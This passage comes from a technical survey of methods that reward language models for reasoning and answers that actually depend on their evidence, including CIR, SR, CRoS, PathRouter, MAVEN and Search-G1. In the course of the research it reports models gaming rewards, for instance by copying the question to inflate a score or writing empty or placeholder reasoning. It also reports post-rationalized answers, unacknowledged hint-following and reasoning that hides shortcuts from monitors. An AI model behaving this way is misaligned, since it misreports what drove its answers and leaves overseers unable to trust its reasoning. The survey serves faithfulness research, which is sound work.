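The advantage shrinks if the developer uses the audit to build or tune the intervention. Chen and colleagues selected their steering examples partly by attention patterns, so better attention patterns would be poor evidence that their method works. CAD raises D by construction. Both methods need a different test, such as replacing a fact in the evidence to see whether the answer changes. Still, choosing one strength or vector leaves far less room to game the audit than adjusting billions of weights.

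### When the model lacks the link

An intervention can strengthen a pathway that is too weak to decide the answer, but it helps much less if the model never connects the evidence to the answer. Without the note, Zhao and Wu's vectors produced the right answer in only 1.7 percent of cases, the same as the unmodified model, so the information had to come from the note.

Zhao and Wu also tested multi-step questions, such as finding a person's new employer and then the city where it is based. With notes alone, Qwen3-8B answered 69.0 percent correctly. Adding the vectors for adopting the notes gave 69.3 percent. Using both vectors lowered the score to 62.2 percent, because the question did not name the intermediate subject and the gate suppressed notes the model needed. Combining the notes with edits that wrote the new facts into the weights gave 76.8 percent, although the edits alone gave only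 5.5 percent. They computed these edits from the facts, without an audit signal. But on single facts, combining the notes with these edits raised wrong use of the notes from 39.2 to 52.7 percent.

Steering can also produce the right output without recreating the normal computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to put verbs in the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as large as the typical change in activations between a prompt with scrambled examples and one with correct examples. Vectors of that typical size had almost no effect. This result covers one task per model, and they chose those tasks because steering worked well on them.

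They got a different result after training a 7-billion-parameter model to write down the current state of a puzzle after each move. When they changed the internal representation of one written state, the model applied the next move to the changed state in 80 percent of cases in one puzzle and 91 percent in another. Edits of the same size in random directions had this effect in about 2 percent of cases. The trained model was computing its next step from what it had written, which is the kind of behavior that a reward for evidence use is meant to produce.

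### A decision rule

Four measurements help to decide between the approaches.

- Replacement with the intervention on. Apply the same vector or attention increase to two versions of a document that differ in one fact. The intervention is identical in both runs, so it cannot supply the answer. If the model now gives the right answer for each version, the link exists and a post-hoc method may be enough. If it fails at every strength that leaves its other abilities intact, training is the better choice.
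- Accuracy with irrelevant and false documents. A post-hoc method is suitable if accuracy holds up, or if a gate can reliably detect when to switch the method off. Otherwise, the developer should consider training on a mix of good and bad documents.
- Total cost and access. High volume favors training, as does releasing the weights to people who may not install the intervention. A trial period or a fault limited to a few topics favors a post-hoc method.
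- Agreement between independent audits. If there is only one trustworthy audit, using it for training leaves nothing to test the result with, so a post-hoc method is safer. Training becomes more reasonable once there is a second audit to hold out.

A developer can also combine post-hoc intervention with training. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* describes GazeVLM (2026), an image model that names regions to look at while it reasons. During training, naming a region reduces the model's attention to the rest of the image, so the model learns with the attention change in place. Alternatively, the developer can generate responses with a steered model, keep those that pass a replacement test, and train the model to produce them without steering.

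A developer can also train the model and keep a run-time check for the cases that training misses. Assefa and Cho propose using their probe to detect when a model has silently chosen between conflicting documents, then prompting and steering the model to disclose the conflict. In their tests, steering only partly controlled disclosure. If the same probe also supplies the training reward, the developer has to test the model with the run-time check off to see how much training changed its behavior.

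## Rewarding reasoning steps that are right and that the answer depends on

A chain of thought is convenient to train on first because the model writes the evidence itself, and a developer can grade, cut or edit it without collecting documents or images. A good reward for reasoning must measure both whether the steps are correct and whether the answer depends on them, but most existing rewards measure only one.

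### Grading the visible steps

A process reward model grades each step of a written solution, and training then favors solutions with high grades. The grader is usually a language model trained on examples of good and bad steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using school mathematics problems. Accuracy was similar, but with feedback on steps, models less often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a step grader on about 800,000 human judgments. It picked correct solutions out of many attempts more reliably than a grader trained on final answers.

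By 2025, outcome rewards had become the dominant method. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes several weaknesses of step graders. The developer has to divide the reasoning into steps, and the right division differs between tasks. The grader gives a score without explaining it. It can also pass a solution whose steps are each correct but do not fit together.

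Wang and colleagues replace the step grades with three scores for the whole reasoning text: the model's confidence in its own tokens, the text's coherence according to a separate 70-billion-parameter model, and its relevance to the question, documents and answer. Training on the combined score improved Llama-3.1-8B by 8.8 points on a mathematics test and 8.7 points on multi-step questions with retrieved documents.

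The relevance score compares the reasoning with the documents, but it does not test whether the documents affected the answer. It also added little when Wang and colleagues used the scores to pick one of several Llama responses. Their picks were correct 78.55 percent of the time with the coherence score alone and 78.57 percent with the weighted combination.

*TRACE* (2026) rewards the structure of the argument, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. Combining this reward with rewards for accuracy and length produced larger gains than those two alone, both on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

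These methods all grade the text. Höth and colleagues point out that a plausible step may not have affected the answer. For example, a model may compute x = 5 from 3x + 7 = 22 before it writes any algebra, and then write out the algebra anyway. A step grader would give the algebra full marks, even though the model would have answered 5 without it.

### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

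Yu and colleagues, who cut reasoning short to see whether the answer was already likely, turn this test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let pₖ be the probability of the model's eventual answer if it has to answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and let p_T be the probability after all T tokens. CIR is the average difference between the two:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

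JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else, so

JS(p, r) = H((p + r) / 2) − [H(p) + H(r)] / 2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

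The table shows two hypothetical models at four truncation points.

| Share of the reasoning kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: probability of the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Model A: JS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B: probability of the answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Model B: JS | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.27 |

Model A's answer was fixed by the first truncation point and the remaining text did not change it, while Model B became confident only as the reasoning progressed.

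CIR also depends on when the answer becomes likely. If Model B's probabilities were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, its CIR would rise to 0.40, even though it would start and finish with the same confidence. A model could therefore raise its CIR just by putting the decisive step later.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether the reasoning is clear enough for another model to follow. A program first deletes the answer from the reasoning. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then derives one answer from the reasoning alone and another from the reasoning together with the question. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Using GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier gave nearly the same scores.

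The algebra for x = 5 would have an SR of 1 and a CIR near 0. A vague plan that the model's answer depends on but nobody else can follow would have a high CIR and an SR of 0. Neither score requires the reasoning to be correct, so a clear derivation of a wrong answer can score well on both. CIR tracks the probability of whatever answer the model gives, and SR compares the verifier's answers only with each other.

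### Forty tasks under an outcome reward

Yu and colleagues took their 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can generate and grade. They mostly chose tasks that the model, Qwen2.5-3B, could solve some of the time. For each task, they trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that began with higher scores tended to end with higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not significantly with gains in CIR.

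Some of the reasoning became empty after training. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, Qwen's entire reasoning was one sentence restating that the player needs to solve the puzzle. Llama-3.2-3B wrote "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copies of Qwen trained to answer without reasoning were about 5 points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On tasks where either score had ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This supports CIR and SR as measures, because they distinguished the tasks on which the model needed its reasoning.

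The same outcome reward improved the reasoning on harder problems. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO made little difference. On five ReasoningGym tasks, the reasoning changed little.

### Expert examples and added rewards

For eight tasks on which CIR and SR were close to zero, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers, and then applied the outcome reward as before.

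| Expert solutions | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at around 30 percent without expert solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. Even two examples improved the reasoning, which suggests that the model could already use written steps but rarely produced useful ones for the outcome reward to reinforce.

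Expert solutions require a stronger model or a person to write them. Adding CIR or SR to the reward does not:

reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

reward = outcome reward + α × SR

A weight of 1.0 gave the best results for both rewards. To save computation, Yu and colleagues measured CIR at ten points in the reasoning instead of after every token. Training on either score generally raised the other, while accuracy stayed close to that from training on the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with CIR gave similar accuracy, but the cost of the verifier prevented repeat runs with SR. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model almost never found the right answer, because neither contains information about how to solve the task.

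A model can raise its SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, because the verifier then has the question in both conditions and its answers are likely to match. Yu and colleagues therefore scored the trained models again with a stricter version, SR−, which removes restatements of the question from the reasoning before passing it to the verifier. SR− also rose during training, so copying the question does not account for the whole improvement.

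### Concrete steps can still be wrong

After training with CIR or SR, more of the reasoning contained concrete steps and explicit calculations. GPT-4o-mini judged this by checking whether such steps were present, which does not show that they were correct.

Some of the example outputs in the study make little sense. The goal of one task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The CIR-trained model filled two lists with unexplained three-digit numbers and answered 557, which appears in neither list. The SR-trained model calculated that each of two possible patterns needed ten swaps, then gave the minimum as −1.

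In one example from MATH, the model trained on the outcome reward alone gave the right answer with wrong reasoning. The problem was to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. The triangle's area also happens to be 4.5, so the solution would earn the outcome reward. If the model needed this calculation to reach 4.5, CIR would reward it too.

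Making an answer depend on wrong reasoning can lower accuracy. Suppose a model recalls the right answer to 80 percent of a set of questions, but its written steps lead to the right answer for only 60 percent. A reward that makes it follow the steps would lower its accuracy by 20 percentage points. A reader who checks the work would still get some benefit, because a mistake in the steps would then be a reason to doubt the answer.

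One way to avoid rewarding bad reasoning is to reward dependence only when a process reward model rates the steps as correct, for example by multiplying the two scores. A weaker safeguard is to reward dependence only when the final answer is correct. The formula with CIR has neither safeguard and can add the CIR bonus even when the answer is wrong. The triangle solution would pass the check on the final answer but should fail the check on the steps.

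### Finding the reasoning tokens that an answer needs

CIR measures how the answer's probability changes as the reasoning grows, but it doesn't score individual tokens. AtManRL, by Höth and colleagues, scores them by hiding the reasoning with an attention mask and learning which tokens it has to restore before the model can produce the answer.

The reward is an average over the mask, so it favors short reasoning. Suppose the answer depends on 30 of 100 tokens, which makes the average 0.30. If the model drops 40 of the other 70 tokens, the average rises to 0.50, even though the answer still depends on the same 30 tokens.

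Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The reasoning became 44 to 46 percent shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. They did not test whether it had become more faithful. The model may have dropped filler or started doing more of the reasoning without writing it down.

The printed formula for the token scores in the April 2026 version appears to be reversed. It gives 1 to a token that stays suppressed and 0 to one that recovers, which seems to contradict the text. Anyone reproducing the method should check the code.

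### What a dependence reward can discourage

In good reasoning, a model often tries one approach, notices an error, and starts again. The final answer may not depend on any tokens from the failed attempt, so including them lowers the average in AtManRL. Höth and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could discourage this backtracking.

In *CRoS*, a different team (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar side effects in several dependence rewards. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two types of puzzle and tested it on new examples of those types and on five other types. They added each dependence reward to the same outcome reward and gave it only for correct answers.

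| Added reward | Accuracy, trained types | Accuracy, other types | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.0% | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| None (outcome reward only) | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Inserted errors | 34.5% | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Scrambled steps | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The model trained with CIR did nearly as well as the outcome-reward model on the puzzle types used in training, but worse than the untrained model on other types. This is compatible with the accuracy results of the original CIR study, because that study tested models on the tasks they had trained on.

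The CIR reward also shortened the reasoning to an average of 316 tokens, from 1,890 with the outcome reward alone. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged 31 percent of the steps informative, compared with 52 percent with the outcome reward alone, and only 30 percent of the CIR-trained reasoning explicitly derived the answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to leave out useful information. It then has to guess, and removing part of the text easily changes a guess, which raises the measured dependence.

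The original CIR study found more concrete steps after training, so the two studies have conflicting results on how this reward affects reasoning. They used different models and tasks, and the later one gave the reward only for correct answers, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

The reward for inserted errors depends on whether the answer changes when a mistake is put into the reasoning, so a model that notices and corrects the mistake gets less reward. After training with this reward, 12 percent of responses contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18 percent under the outcome reward alone. In Countdown, an arithmetic game, 31 percent of steps attempted a calculation, compared with 80 percent. Counting words is a crude way to measure self-correction, but the fall in attempted calculations is also consistent with less self-correction.

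### Scrambling the steps

Yu, Chen and colleagues propose changing the order of the steps instead of their content. Their method, CRoS, treats each line of reasoning as a step, makes two random reorderings, and calculates

F = log p(answer | question, reasoning) − average of log p(answer | question, scrambled reasoning)

where the log-probabilities are averages over the answer's tokens. A high F means that the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. The method ranks the correct responses to each question by F and gives the highest a bonus of λ and the lowest a penalty of the same size. Ranking puts different questions on the same scale, but it also produces the full range of bonuses when the values of F hardly differ.

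Scrambling avoids one problem with deletion because it keeps every line available. To compare the measures, Yu, Chen and colleagues took a sentence that revealed the answer and inserted it at different points in the reasoning. A truncation score called Early Answering ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where the sentence was, while F ranged from 0.07 to 0.12. But F is much smaller overall, and in relative terms it varied slightly more than the score for inserted errors, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

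Testing whether the order of the steps matters doesn't fully test whether the answer depends on them. If a solution calculates the cost of three items on separate lines and then adds them up, the first three lines can come in any order, even though the answer may need all of them. The method also takes its probabilities from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so F measures how much the original model relies on the order of the steps. The trained model could rely on it less.

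The scrambling reward did improve accuracy on the other puzzle types, and it increased the number of answers with sound reasoning by a smaller amount. In a test with repeated sampling, 45.8 percent of the answers were correct, and 19.4 percent were correct with reasoning that a judge model accepted. With the outcome reward alone, the figures were 44.2 and 18.8 percent. In both cases, between 42 and 43 percent of the correct answers had acceptable reasoning, so the scrambling reward did not make the reasoning behind a given correct answer more likely to be sound.

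The table's last column comes from a test that was not part of the reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor says the answer is 32. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The CRoS-trained model acknowledged it in 34.0 percent of these cases, compared with 20.2 percent for the untrained model.

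However, the model also followed hints more often after training. Its sycophancy score, which measures this tendency, rose from 10.6 to 21.8 percent. If this score is the share of all answers that a hint changed, the share that changed without the model acknowledging the hint rose from about 8 to about 14 percent. The model also declined fewer of the questions it should have declined. On one set of unsolvable questions, its refusal rate fell from 11.3 to 4.0 percent.

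Yu, Chen and colleagues suspect that this drawback is inherent in rewarding answers that depend on the reasoning. If the answer follows the reasoning more closely, it also follows anything misleading in the reasoning. For example, the model may write down a tentative answer to an unanswerable question and then repeat it in its final response.

### When cutting the reasoning only tests its format

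A dependence reward can also fail to raise the dependence it targets. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. They trained Qwen3-8B with

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and dep is 1 if the full reasoning leads to a different decision from a shortened version. A correct decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the reasoning and 1 if it did not.

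The bonus made no measurable difference. The main accuracy score, macro-F1, which weights speaking and silence equally, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.549 with the bonus. Repeating the same training with different random seeds produced larger differences than these. The answers did not depend more on the reasoning either.

Mendi and Bent trace the problem to how the model behaves without its reasoning. With no reasoning at all, Qwen3-8B chose to speak at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning short pushed it toward this behavior, and replacing the cut part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions. Much of the measured dependence therefore came from having a normal block of reasoning, regardless of its content.

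If the model usually speaks when given a shortened version of its reasoning, most correct decisions to stay silent will earn the bonus automatically, even if the content of the reasoning had no effect on them.

Mendi and Bent also used the filler as a control. They kept the first half of the real reasoning and compared the result with filler alone. The real text moved decisions back toward those the model made with its full reasoning, so its content had a modest effect. They recommend basing future rewards on comparisons that control for format in this way, but they did not train a model on such a reward.

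Scores based on probability also have a problem with yes-or-no decisions. In these experiments, the model gave its chosen action a probability near 1 whether the reasoning was intact, missing or corrupted. A measure of probability changes, such as CIR, can detect little in that case. Separately, when all eight samples for a conversation made the same wrong decision, their rewards were equal, so neither the reward for correctness nor the bonus could push the model toward the right decision.

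### Rewarding explanations that report what changed the answer

Some newer work trains models to report what influenced their answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they add "secretly", the model says Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

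The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every inserted word, or none of them, would earn the reward only half the time.

Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. For inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 in Qwen3-8B. If the model mentions half of the words, a correlation of 0.536 means it correctly includes or omits about 77 percent of them.

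They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. These answers correlated with the word's real influence (0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen), but the models still failed to mention the word in their explanations.

The skill did not transfer well to other influences. Cheah and colleagues took the Llama model trained on inserted words and tested it on hints about someone's opinion, such as a teacher's preferred answer. The correlation was only 0.178. Qwen showed no such transfer. Both models also learned to write shorter explanations, particularly when they judged that the inserted word had no effect, which leaves readers with less to check.

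The training labels record whether each word changed the original model's answer. As the weights change, a word may start or stop affecting the answer while its label stays the same. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from answers drifting toward the old labels. Cheah and colleagues did not measure this drift, and they propose recalculating the labels during training.

This method also has a different aim from CIR. The model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so the explanation cannot have contributed to that answer. The reward can make the explanation a more accurate account of what did contribute to it.

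*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tries to make the written reasoning carry the information that determines the answer, by changing how training is structured instead of adding a reward. Standard reinforcement learning could raise the reward while the model said little about the shortcuts it used. With the modified training, more of the shortcut use passed through the reasoning, where a monitor could see it. A model trained this way can still take a shortcut, but a developer who reads the reasoning is more likely to find it.

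## Rewarding search agents for using the documents they retrieve

A search agent is a language model that reasons, queries a search tool and reads the documents it returns, repeating these steps until it answers. Khan and Bhuyan's tests suggest that an outcome reward alone does not make the agent cite its sources more faithfully.

### Rewarding the right search results

One remedy is to check whether the agent found the right documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PathRouter*, train agents that search a graph of linked facts. Their training questions come with gold passages, which contain the facts needed for the answer. The reward is

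reward = F1 + 0.5 × P + shaping terms

F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. P is the average word overlap between everything the agent retrieved and each gold passage. The shaping terms are small bonuses and penalties, such as 0.2 for searching more than once on a question the agent gets right.

PathRouter also changes how strongly each response affects the weights. It multiplies the GRPO advantage by a number that depends on both the answer and the search:

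| Answer | Overlap with gold passages | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | 1.0 |
| Correct | Low | 0.5 |
| Wrong | High | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Low | 1.0 |

A correct answer after a poor search gets half the usual credit, and a wrong answer after a good search gets less than a third of the usual penalty. When the overlap is low, a frozen copy of the model, which is given the gold passages, also guides the agent's reasoning and queries token by token.

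Across six sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model reached an average F1 of 62.7, compared with 57.8 for Graph-R1, an earlier method for the same kind of search. At 3B, the scores were 54.3 and 51.3. P contributed little to accuracy. Removing it lowered F1 on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions, only from 70.1 to 69.5, but lowered the overlap with gold passages from 53.1 to 47.2. Because the model is trained to increase that overlap, the higher overlap with P is weak evidence that the answers depend on the documents.

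In one of the paper's examples, agents had to find the salary of the governor of the state where the writer Kevin Sessums was born. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO searched repeatedly, reported that it could not find the salary, and then gave the correct figure of $122,160. The PathRouter agent gave the same figure after retrieving a passage that contained it. P was 0.028 for the first agent and 0.139 for the second, so the reward favors the better search.

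Another example shows the weakness of P. The question asks who directed a romantic comedy with Ludacris and a star of the series *7th Heaven*. The answer is Garry Marshall, who directed *New Year's Eve*. The PathRouter agent found that Barret Swatek had acted in the series, claimed that she had starred alongside Ludacris, and named Marshall. None of the retrieved text that Wang and colleagues print places Swatek in the film, though they present the reasoning as valid. The cast list that the agent retrieved includes Jessica Biel, a star of *7th Heaven*. P was 0.111, just above the 0.1 threshold for high overlap, even though the agent's reasoning did not follow from the correct evidence it had found.

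### Rewarding changes to an evidence list

Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, reward each step in building a list of evidence. Their model reads a long text instead of searching for documents. Before answering, it can add a passage to the list, link two passages or drop one. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model, the verifier, then measures the value of the list E:

V(E) = [ℓ(no evidence) − ℓ(E)] / ℓ(no evidence)

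Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability that the verifier gives to the tokens of the correct answer. V is 0 if the list does not help the verifier and close to 1 if it makes the correct answer nearly certain. The rewards follow from changes in V:

- Adding a passage earns 0.6 times the immediate change in V, plus 0.4 times the amount by which V would fall if the passage were missing from the final list.
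- Dropping a passage earns the resulting change in V, so removing a misleading passage pays and removing a useful one costs.
- Linking passages i and j earns V(E) − V(E without i) − V(E without j) + V(E without both), if this is positive. It is positive when the two are worth more together than separately.

For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born. One passage names the director and another gives that person's birthplace. Suppose neither passage raises V alone, but together they raise it to 0.3. Adding the first earns 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, adding the second earns 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.30, and linking them earns 0.30. If the reward counted only immediate changes in V, adding the first passage would earn nothing.

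On LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts, this method did better than an outcome reward and better than an outcome reward combined with overlap with the gold evidence:

| Model | Outcome reward | Outcome and overlap | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8% | 40.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 48.8% |

V measures how useful the list is to the verifier, which is given only the question and the list. The trained model still has the whole text and its own memory, and can take its answer from either. Gao and Marttinen warn that the list is not guaranteed to be a faithful explanation.

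### Predicting whether the agent needed and used its documents

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on two tests of the agent itself. The first turns off the search tool and checks whether the model can still answer correctly. The second deletes the retrieved documents from a finished response but keeps the question, search queries and reasoning, then has the model answer again and checks whether the answer changes.

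Running both tests on every training response would be expensive. In 25 training updates, the agent produces 16,000 responses to 3,200 questions, so the tests would need up to 19,200 extra generations. Search-G1 runs them on 300 separate questions, which takes at most 1,800, and trains two probes to predict the results:

- b is the predicted probability that the model can answer the question without searching. The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before any search.
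- d is the predicted probability that deleting the documents would change the answer. The probe reads the activations at the end of the answer.

For the 3B model, the probe for d had an AUROC of 0.959 on Natural Questions (NQ) and 0.871 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions. Simple clues did much worse, with AUROCs on NQ of 0.548 for the number of searches and 0.589 for the word overlap between the answer and the documents.

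Deleting the retrieved documents can miss a real dependence on them, because the agent may already have copied the evidence into its reasoning. If it has written "the company opened in 1998", it can still answer 1998 after the documents are deleted. Cheng and colleagues checked for this by deleting the reasoning as well. On NQ, the share of answers that changed rose only from 72.4 to 74.7 percent, and the two tests agreed on 95.3 percent of responses. The results were similar on HotpotQA and for the 7B model, so copying was a minor problem on these short questions. It could matter more when an agent takes long notes.

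Recall probably hides more of a model's use of the documents. In a set of 3,663 correct NQ responses, deleting the documents left 1,648 answers (45 percent) unchanged. When Cheng and colleagues instead replaced the correct answer in the documents with a false one, between 3 and 7 percent stayed the same, depending on the training method. These figures come from different sets of responses, but a model that can both read and recall would produce a gap in this direction, and such a model gets a low d.

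### How the reward combines the two probes

A correct answer earns at least nearly 1, and the probes determine the rest:

reward with search = 1 + λ × d × (1 − b) − η × c

reward without search = 1 + α × b

Here c is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0.05 for a wrong answer and −0.1 for a response in the wrong format, so no score from the probes can make the reward for a wrong answer higher than the reward for a correct one.

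The factor (1 − b) reduces the bonus for relying on documents when the model already knows the answer. The table gives the rewards for d = 0.9, first with round illustrative values (λ = 0.5, α = 0.2, η = 0.1) and then with the values used in the experiments (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, η = 0.02).

| Correct response | Illustrative, b = 0.2 | Illustrative, b = 0.9 | Experiments, b = 0.2 | Experiments, b = 0.9 |
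|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1.36 | 1.05 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| Repeated search | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| No search | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.45 |

Searching once earns the highest reward when the model probably lacks the answer (b = 0.2), while answering directly earns the highest reward when it probably knows the answer (b = 0.9). The two earn the same reward when b = λd / (λd + α), which is 0.69 with the illustrative values and 0.52 with those from the experiments.

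GRPO weakens this effect because it compares only responses to the same question, and b is the same for all of them. Suppose every response in a group is correct and used one search. The factor (1 − b) shrinks all the reward differences by the same proportion, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels this. With the values from the experiments and b = 0.9, responses with d = 0.9 and d = 0.1 earn 1.054 and 1.006. With b = 0.2 they earn 1.432 and 1.048, but the advantages are the same in both cases. Cheng and colleagues prove this in general. If the agent always searches, the reward pushes it toward answers that change under deletion just as strongly on questions it could have answered from memory as on questions it couldn't.

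### Accuracy, replaced facts and search counts

Cheng and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They compared Search-G1 with other rewards. One was Search-R1, which rewards correct answers, and to which they added a fixed bonus of 0.5 for correct answers given without searching. Another used GPT-5 to score how well the documents support each response.

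The table shows the results on NQ. "Original answer kept" is the share of correct answers given after a search that stayed the same after the evaluator replaced the answer in the documents, so lower is better.

| Model and reward | Correct answers | Original answer kept | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Search-R1 | 35.2% | 4.9% | 3.28 |
| 3B, GPT-5 judge | 40.2% | 3.8% | 3.24 |
| 3B, Search-G1 | 45.3% | 3.4% | 2.09 |
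| 7B, Search-R1 | 41.7% | 4.6% | 3.09 |
| 7B, GPT-5 judge | 47.0% | 3.3% | 2.98 |
| 7B, Search-G1 | 51.2% | 2.8% | 1.86 |

Search-G1 was also more accurate than both on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, beating the judge by 2.6 to 4.4 points. There was little room to improve on the replacement test, since the untrained models kept the original answer in only 6.9 percent (3B) and 6.1 percent (7B) of cases. Search-G1's lead over the judge on this test was half a point or less.

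Each result is an average of four training runs. On NQ, the differences from Search-R1 in all three columns were statistically significant at both model sizes. When Cheng and colleagues compared Search-G1 with the best other method on each measure, the difference in accuracy was not significant at either size. The gain over Search-R1 was also largely limited to the training dataset. A 3B agent trained on NQ beat its Search-R1 counterpart by 10.1 points on NQ but by less than one point on each of the other three datasets, where the confidence intervals included zero.

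Cheng and colleagues did not use the replacement test in the reward, but they used its results on separate validation questions to choose settings for every method. This makes the test a weaker check than a held-out audit, which would play no part in choosing the model.

Search-G1 aims to teach agents to search only when they need to. A test on 1,000 HotpotQA questions suggests that the agents mainly learned to stop after one search. The 3B agent searched 1.06 times on average on questions it could answer without searching, compared with 1.05 times over all questions. The 7B agent averaged about 0.91 searches in both cases. Repeated searches became rare. The 3B agent searched more than once on 4.0 percent of the questions it could answer without searching, compared with 48.9 percent for Search-R1. The cancellation of b in GRPO may partly explain why the agents still search when they don't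 need to, because if an agent searches in every response, there is no direct answer to earn a higher reward.

### What human readers found

Three annotators read 180 correct answers that each 3B agent gave after searching, and judged whether the retrieved documents supported them. They found full support for 73.3 percent of Search-G1's answers, 67.8 percent of those from the agent trained with the GPT-5 judge, and 47.2 percent of Search-R1's. They found no support for 5.0, 8.3 and 17.2 percent, respectively.

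These samples contain only correct answers, and each agent's sample covers different questions. A second audit used the same 600 NQ questions for every agent and also counted failures. An agent scored 1 for a correct direct answer or a correct searched answer with full support, 0.5 for a correct answer with partial support, and 0 otherwise. The averages were 0.360 for Search-G1, 0.355 for the GPT-5 judge and 0.275 for Search-R1. The 95 percent confidence intervals for Search-G1 (0.322 to 0.399) and the GPT-5 judge (0.317 to 0.394) overlap almost completely.

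This score gives direct answers full marks even though no document supports them. Without these answers, Search-G1 would score 0.240 and the judge 0.245, calculated from the rounded shares. Search-G1 therefore only matched the judge on supported answers, but it used about a third fewer searches on NQ and made no calls to GPT-5 during training.

The annotators judged whether a document supports an answer, and a post-rationalized answer can pass that test. A control experiment on 2WikiMultiHopQA gives some evidence that d itself matters. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the values of d among correct responses to the same question that had the same search cost. This kept the sizes of the rewards the same but broke their link to individual responses. Average human support was 0.63 after training with shuffled values and 0.73 with the real ones. GRPO's advantages also correlated with human support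 when computed from the real values (0.41), but not when computed from the shuffled ones (0.02).

### Removing parts of the reward

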